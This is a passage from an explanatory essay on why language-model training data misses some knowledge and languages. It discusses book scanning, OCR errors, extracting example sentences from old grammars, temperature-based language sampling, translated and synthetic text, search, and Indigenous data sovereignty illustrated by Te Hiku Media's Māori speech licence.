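A gap in the record matters less if a model can reach the missing truth another way, as it often can in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no known proof until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released one he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. No corpus could have contained the proof, but it follows from axioms that mathematicians had written down long before.

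Models can also learn to reason from text that isn't about the world. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) removed real-world knowledge from examples of deduction, induction and abduction (inferring a likely explanation), then trained models on them. The models also improved on realistic tasks, though all the tests were in English.

No amount of reasoning can recover a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, if it left no trace. Suppose a village council in 1890 gave water first to either the upper fields or the lower ones, and nothing that survives depends on which. Call the two possible histories W₁ and W₂, and the corpus C. By Bayes' rule,

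P(W₁ | C) / P(W₂ | C) = [P(C | W₁) / P(C | W₂)] × [P(W₁) / P(W₂)]

The corpus is equally likely under both histories, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the corpus does not change the odds. A model can still guess from what other villages did. It may often be right, but it will tend to be wrong about villages that did something unusual.

Text can also be ambiguous where it exists. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) points out that many states of the world can produce similar words, so text alone does not determine which state is real, and more text may not resolve the ambiguity.

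Many facts that nobody wrote down are easier to recover, because they left indirect evidence or someone can still check them. The distances in *Connecting the Dots* were enough to identify Paris. In the two-region example, the 200,000 people whose language nobody writes had no chance of entering the corpus, but a researcher could visit them and ask what they think.

Experiments can recover part of what people knew about medicinal plants. Chemists can test whether a bark lowers fever even after the last person who used it has died, and an AI system connected to a laboratory could do the same. But no experiment can show what that person called the tree or how they decided when a child needed the bark. Without that person's advice, the chemists would also have little idea which of thousands of barks to test first.

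## Attempts to widen coverage and their limits

Most attempts to widen coverage fix only one of the stages a statement passes through to reach the corpus. For example, scanning a library doesn't help cover a language that nobody writes, and repeating the Javanese text already in a corpus doesn't add any new text.

### Scanning books

Some AI companies now buy printed books and scan them. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars within about a year to buy millions of books, cut off their spines and scan the pages, according to court filings described in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*. A federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use. Anthropic told Fortune that it buys books through ordinary commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare ones (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000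 copies*).

Bulk buying favours books that are easy to get in large numbers. A company called 2077AI asked the Dutch bookseller in Sataua's article for 3,001 titles, mostly published in 2020 and 2021 by academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Oxford University Press. It did not say why it wanted them. If they were for training, they would add recent text on business, engineering and medicine, which the English-language web already covers well.

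A national library collects more evenly within its own country, because publishers there often have to deposit a copy of everything they print. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the newspapers ever published in the country.

In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) tested how adding copyrighted books and newspapers to training data affects performance. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two corpora. The first had 40 billion words from the web, public documents, books out of copyright and other open sources. The second added 26 billion words of this copyrighted material. Models trained on the second corpus tended to perform better on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

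The second corpus also had about 16 billion more words from other sources, partly because the team kept the ratio of foreign to Norwegian text constant. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the first made about three passes over its corpus and the second about two.

The team also gave the first model extra training on separate parts of the collection, and fiction seemed to make it worse. The fiction was less than half the size of the non-fiction, so the model reread it more than twice as often in the same number of steps, which may explain some of the harm. The test tasks were also mostly ones such as answering factual questions, summarising and translating, which may not draw on what a model learns from novels.

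### Errors in scanned text

Imperfect scans can still be useful training data. In *Operationalizing a National Digital Library* (2021), Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues trained an earlier model on the Norwegian library's digital collections, including somewhat noisy scans. Their model beat a multilingual one of the time on several Norwegian tasks.

Scanned text in a large European language may contain few visibly damaged words. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, contains 3.1 billion words of scans from the Internet Archive. A program that checks for malformed words, such as those with a digit or capital letter in the middle, flagged 1.83 percent of the scanned words and 0.26 percent of the words in cleanly transcribed texts. The difference, 1.57 percentage points, is about one word in 64. The true error rate is probably higher, because the program cannot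 detect mistakes that produce another plausible word.

Smaller languages can need much more manual work. *Exploring Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer via Transliteration-Based MLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an attempt to extract text from 400 page images of books in Chakma, a language of Bangladesh and north-eastern India. One tool misread the joined letters of the Bangla script, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes left out whole sentences. The researchers corrected one book entirely by hand and another in part.

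Better software can also improve the text extracted from old scans. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene model whose developers obtained old books and newspapers from the national library. Some came with machine-readable text so poor that the developers ran character recognition again with newer tools.

Even then, scans may supply only a little of the text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained partly on books from archive.org and the Tamil Digital Library. Only 0.72 billion tokens in its first pool of text came from outside the web, compared with about 46 billion in its 13 web collections after deduplication.

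Developers can also discard what libraries have scanned. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open corpus, draws on more than 130,000 books from a Library of Congress collection, but only those in English. Such a rule could remove text in many languages from the Harvard collection, where Cargnelutti and colleagues detected more than a million tokens in each of 230 languages. Lowry-Duda and colleagues have since labelled the language of each paragraph without deleting any, so developers can choose which languages to keep.

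### Sentences from old grammars

Most languages have few books to scan, but linguists have spent centuries writing grammars and dictionaries, many of which contain example sentences with translations. One collection of these works covers more than 4,000 languages, while web pages reliably supply translated sentences in only about 200.

In *Mobilizing the Archive*, Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026) built software to extract such sentences. One model converts each page image to text. A second uses the text and page layout to match sentences with their translations, which may be in parallel columns or on alternate lines. The software found an average of 2,578 sentence pairs per language across 20 languages, with totals from 137 for Dogri to 14,263 for Iloko.

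The researchers had Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, translate new sentences into each language, first without help and then with 512 similar pairs in its prompt. They also used the pairs to train NLLB, a translation model from Meta that covers about 200 languages. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, based on how many character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

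| Languages | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, 512 examples | NLLB | NLLB after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 that NLLB does not cover | 9.4 | 30.8 | – | 6.8 |
| 9 that NLLB covers | 20.8 | 29.7 | 36.7 | 21.2 |

Including a few thousand sentences in a prompt helped a great deal, but training NLLB further on them made it much worse at languages it already covered. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a small local dataset therefore needs to check that the gains outweigh the losses. NLLB without extra training usually did better on languages it already covered than Qwen did with examples in its prompt.

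Qwen's gain varied with the source of the test sentences. For 11 languages, the sentences came from FLORES, a standard translation dataset, and the examples raised scores by about 8 points on average. For the other nine, the sentences came from linguists' annotated texts or earlier research projects, and the average gain was about 25 points. Those sentences may resemble the ones in grammars, which would make the examples unusually helpful. But Qwen also started with lower scores in most of these languages, so it had more room to improve. In Dogri, the examples did not help, probably because the researchers' automatic conversion between writing systems was poor.

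These gains are in translation, not in knowledge of the people who speak the languages. A grammar may use a sentence about a canoe to illustrate a verb ending without explaining how to build a canoe.

### Giving scarce languages more weight

Weighting each statement by the inverse of its inclusion probability would require probabilities that nobody knows. Developers can instead adjust the shares of whole languages through *temperature-based sampling*. If language i makes up a share q_i of the corpus, its share of the training examples becomes

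p_i = q_i^α / Σ q_j^α

With α = 1, each language keeps its share of the corpus, and with α = 0, all languages get equal shares. The calculation is the same as for temperature in text generation, with α = 1/T. Here developers choose a temperature above 1, which brings the shares closer together.

Suppose a corpus has 990 billion tokens of English and 10 billion of Javanese, and a developer trains a model on one trillion tokens drawn from it.

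| α | Javanese share of training | Passes over the Javanese text | English tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 990 billion |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 961 billion |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 909 billion |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 799 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 500 billion |

Because the amount of Javanese text is fixed, giving it a larger share of the training means repeating it more. De la Rosa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues as evidence that three passes over a corpus are far from exhausting it. The study found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes helped less and less. By that standard, the developer in the example could set α to about 0.7, which would give Javanese only 4 percent of the training.

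Repeating text also doesn't correct any skew within a language. If most of the Javanese text were scripture, nine passes would give the model nine times as much training on scripture but still teach it little about how people chat.

Meng and colleagues used temperature-based sampling when they trained NLLB on their extracted sentences. Iloko had 104 times as many pairs as Dogri, and sampling with α = 0.5 would reduce that ratio to about 10. The training still did not help, so a better balance between languages evidently could not make up for the small amount and uneven quality of the text.

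### Translated and model-written text

Machine translation is a cheap way to add text in a scarce language. In the Slovene project, 7.7 percent of the corpus, or 1.55 billion tokens, was instruction-style text translated from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. Translation suits material that is the same everywhere, such as arithmetic or a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

Translating foreign text into a language can make that language's corpus less representative of local subjects. Suppose a corpus has 50 Slovene pages about Slovene weddings and 1,000 English pages about weddings elsewhere. Translating the English pages would give the model 21 times as much Slovene text about weddings, but the share describing Slovene weddings would fall from 100 percent to less than 5 percent.

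Translated language can also sound wrong. In Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes Vietnamese models trained or tested with automatic translations. The models often failed because the phrasing was highly unnatural, even where each word made sense. He thinks translation can give a language a start but is unlikely to solve the problem. Much of the older translated text comes from formal sources such as political proceedings, and a model that learns from it may sound awkward in conversation.

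Unchecked translations pose a further risk. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes well-intentioned people who created web pages in languages they did not know well enough to spot errors. Crawlers then collected the pages as training data. Such pages add to the machine-translated text that already makes up much of the web in some small languages.

*Synthetic data*, text that a model writes for training, has a similar limit. It can present facts in more useful forms. For example, a model could turn a table of Nigerian health statistics into hundreds of sentences, which might help if models learn figures better from prose than from tables. But the sentences cannot supply a figure that the table lacks. Synthetic data can also pass on the opinions of the model that wrote it, as happened when smaller models learned political preferences from the answers of opinionated ones.

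One way to reduce that risk is to have a model write only the questions and to take the answers from existing text. TypewriterLM's developers did this with passages from before 1913. The same method could turn a local archive into training examples, although the questions would still reflect the model that wrote them.

### Looking things up

A model connected to a search engine can look up facts it did not learn in training, including on pages that appeared after training ended or that a filter removed from its corpus. Search is especially useful for rare facts, because one good page in the prompt can be enough. For example, a model that found the final report of Nigeria's 2024 survey of population and health could read figures that models rarely recalled from memory.

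Search cannot find a paper file that nobody has scanned or a practice that nobody has described. It may also miss pages behind a login or in a language that the search engine handles badly. A translation model could not use the grammars in Meng and colleagues' study until someone had scanned them and software had extracted the sentences. After that, retrieving the right examples worked better than training on them.

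The pages that search does find can be as skewed as the training corpus, as the tests with state media articles showed. The results also depend on what the model searches for, so a search for "effective forest management" might leave out Indigenous methods, just as the models' own answers did.

### Recording speech on a community's terms

Knowledge that people pass on by talking has to be recorded before any of the other remedies can help. In 2018, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand took ten days to collect more than 300 hours of people reading Māori phrases aloud, and used the recordings to build speech recognition software. Such software can then transcribe older recordings, so a small amount of new recording can make a much larger audio archive searchable.

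Te Hiku Media wrote a licence for the recordings, based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Under this principle, the broadcaster looks after the data but does not own it, and any benefit from the data should go to the people it came from. An outside company therefore needs permission to use the recordings and has to show how that use would benefit Māori.

The licence is an example of *Indigenous data sovereignty*, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control how others collect and use data about them, including their languages and knowledge. Two researchers at the United Nations University (UNU) argued for it in a UN Chronicle article of September 2026. According to UNU's summary, *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026), the article calls for Indigenous peoples to have "meaningful authority" over how developers use these materials. Speakers at a United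 Nations panel called for free, prior and informed consent, which means a community can refuse before collection begins.

Much of the demand for control comes from past experience. Koyejo says there is a long history of outsiders "parachuting into different communities and taking data" without any local benefit. A community may also want to keep certain knowledge private. If it publishes how it uses a medicinal plant, a company could sell a product based on that knowledge, or collectors could strip the forest of the plant.

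Consent is a harder problem with old documents. The speakers quoted in a grammar from 1920 could not have agreed to their words being used to train AI, and their descendants may not know the book exists. Meng and colleagues have made their extracted sentences public, which helps anyone building a translator but gives the communities no say over who builds one.

### The cost of being left out

The main argument against communities withholding their data is that AI will then serve them worse. Koyejo gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works only in English, which would add to existing inequality in places with few doctors. The UN Chronicle article (United Nations, 2026) also warns that if Indigenous peoples are poorly represented in the data, AI may reduce thousands of communities to a handful of stereotypes. Its support for Indigenous control is therefore not an argument for staying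 out of training data altogether.

The two concerns conflict less if a community can share some things and keep others private. A speech recogniser needs many hours of ordinary sentences for training, but these don't have to include which bark treats a fever. A community could license recordings of everyday talk for health or school software and withhold its plant knowledge. Withholding material would be a greater drawback for a model meant to answer questions about the community itself, because the model would have to rely on outsiders' accounts. The books and articles that outsiders have already published would remain in circulation whatever the community withheld.

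A licence also works only if it stays attached to the data and developers respect it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project on where training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 AI training datasets. It found that more than half of the licences were wrongly categorised and that over 70 percent of the datasets lacked essential attribution information (cited in Noh, 2026, *The Data We Don't See*). A restriction could easily be lost when developers copy datasets from one another.

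Noh uses South Korea as an example to propose that governments treat cultural data as infrastructure. Korean music, films and television already reach a worldwide audience, so the country lacks control over its cultural data more than it lacks coverage. Foreign platforms decide which songs and programmes people see, and foreign developers can train models on Korean work without consulting the artists. Noh argues that South Korea's approach, based partly on its AI Basic Act, could help other countries regain control over how developers use their culture.

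That argument is about who controls cultural work and who profits from it, and Noh gives no evidence that the approach has made any model better informed about Korea. Stricter control could even make foreign models less informed, if their developers responded by training on foreigners' writing about Korea instead of Korean work.

Norway has measured part of this trade-off. Its culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence to help design a payment scheme for authors. The library and two universities trained their models with the consent of rights holders. Adding copyrighted books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but the team decided not to release the ones trained on this material.
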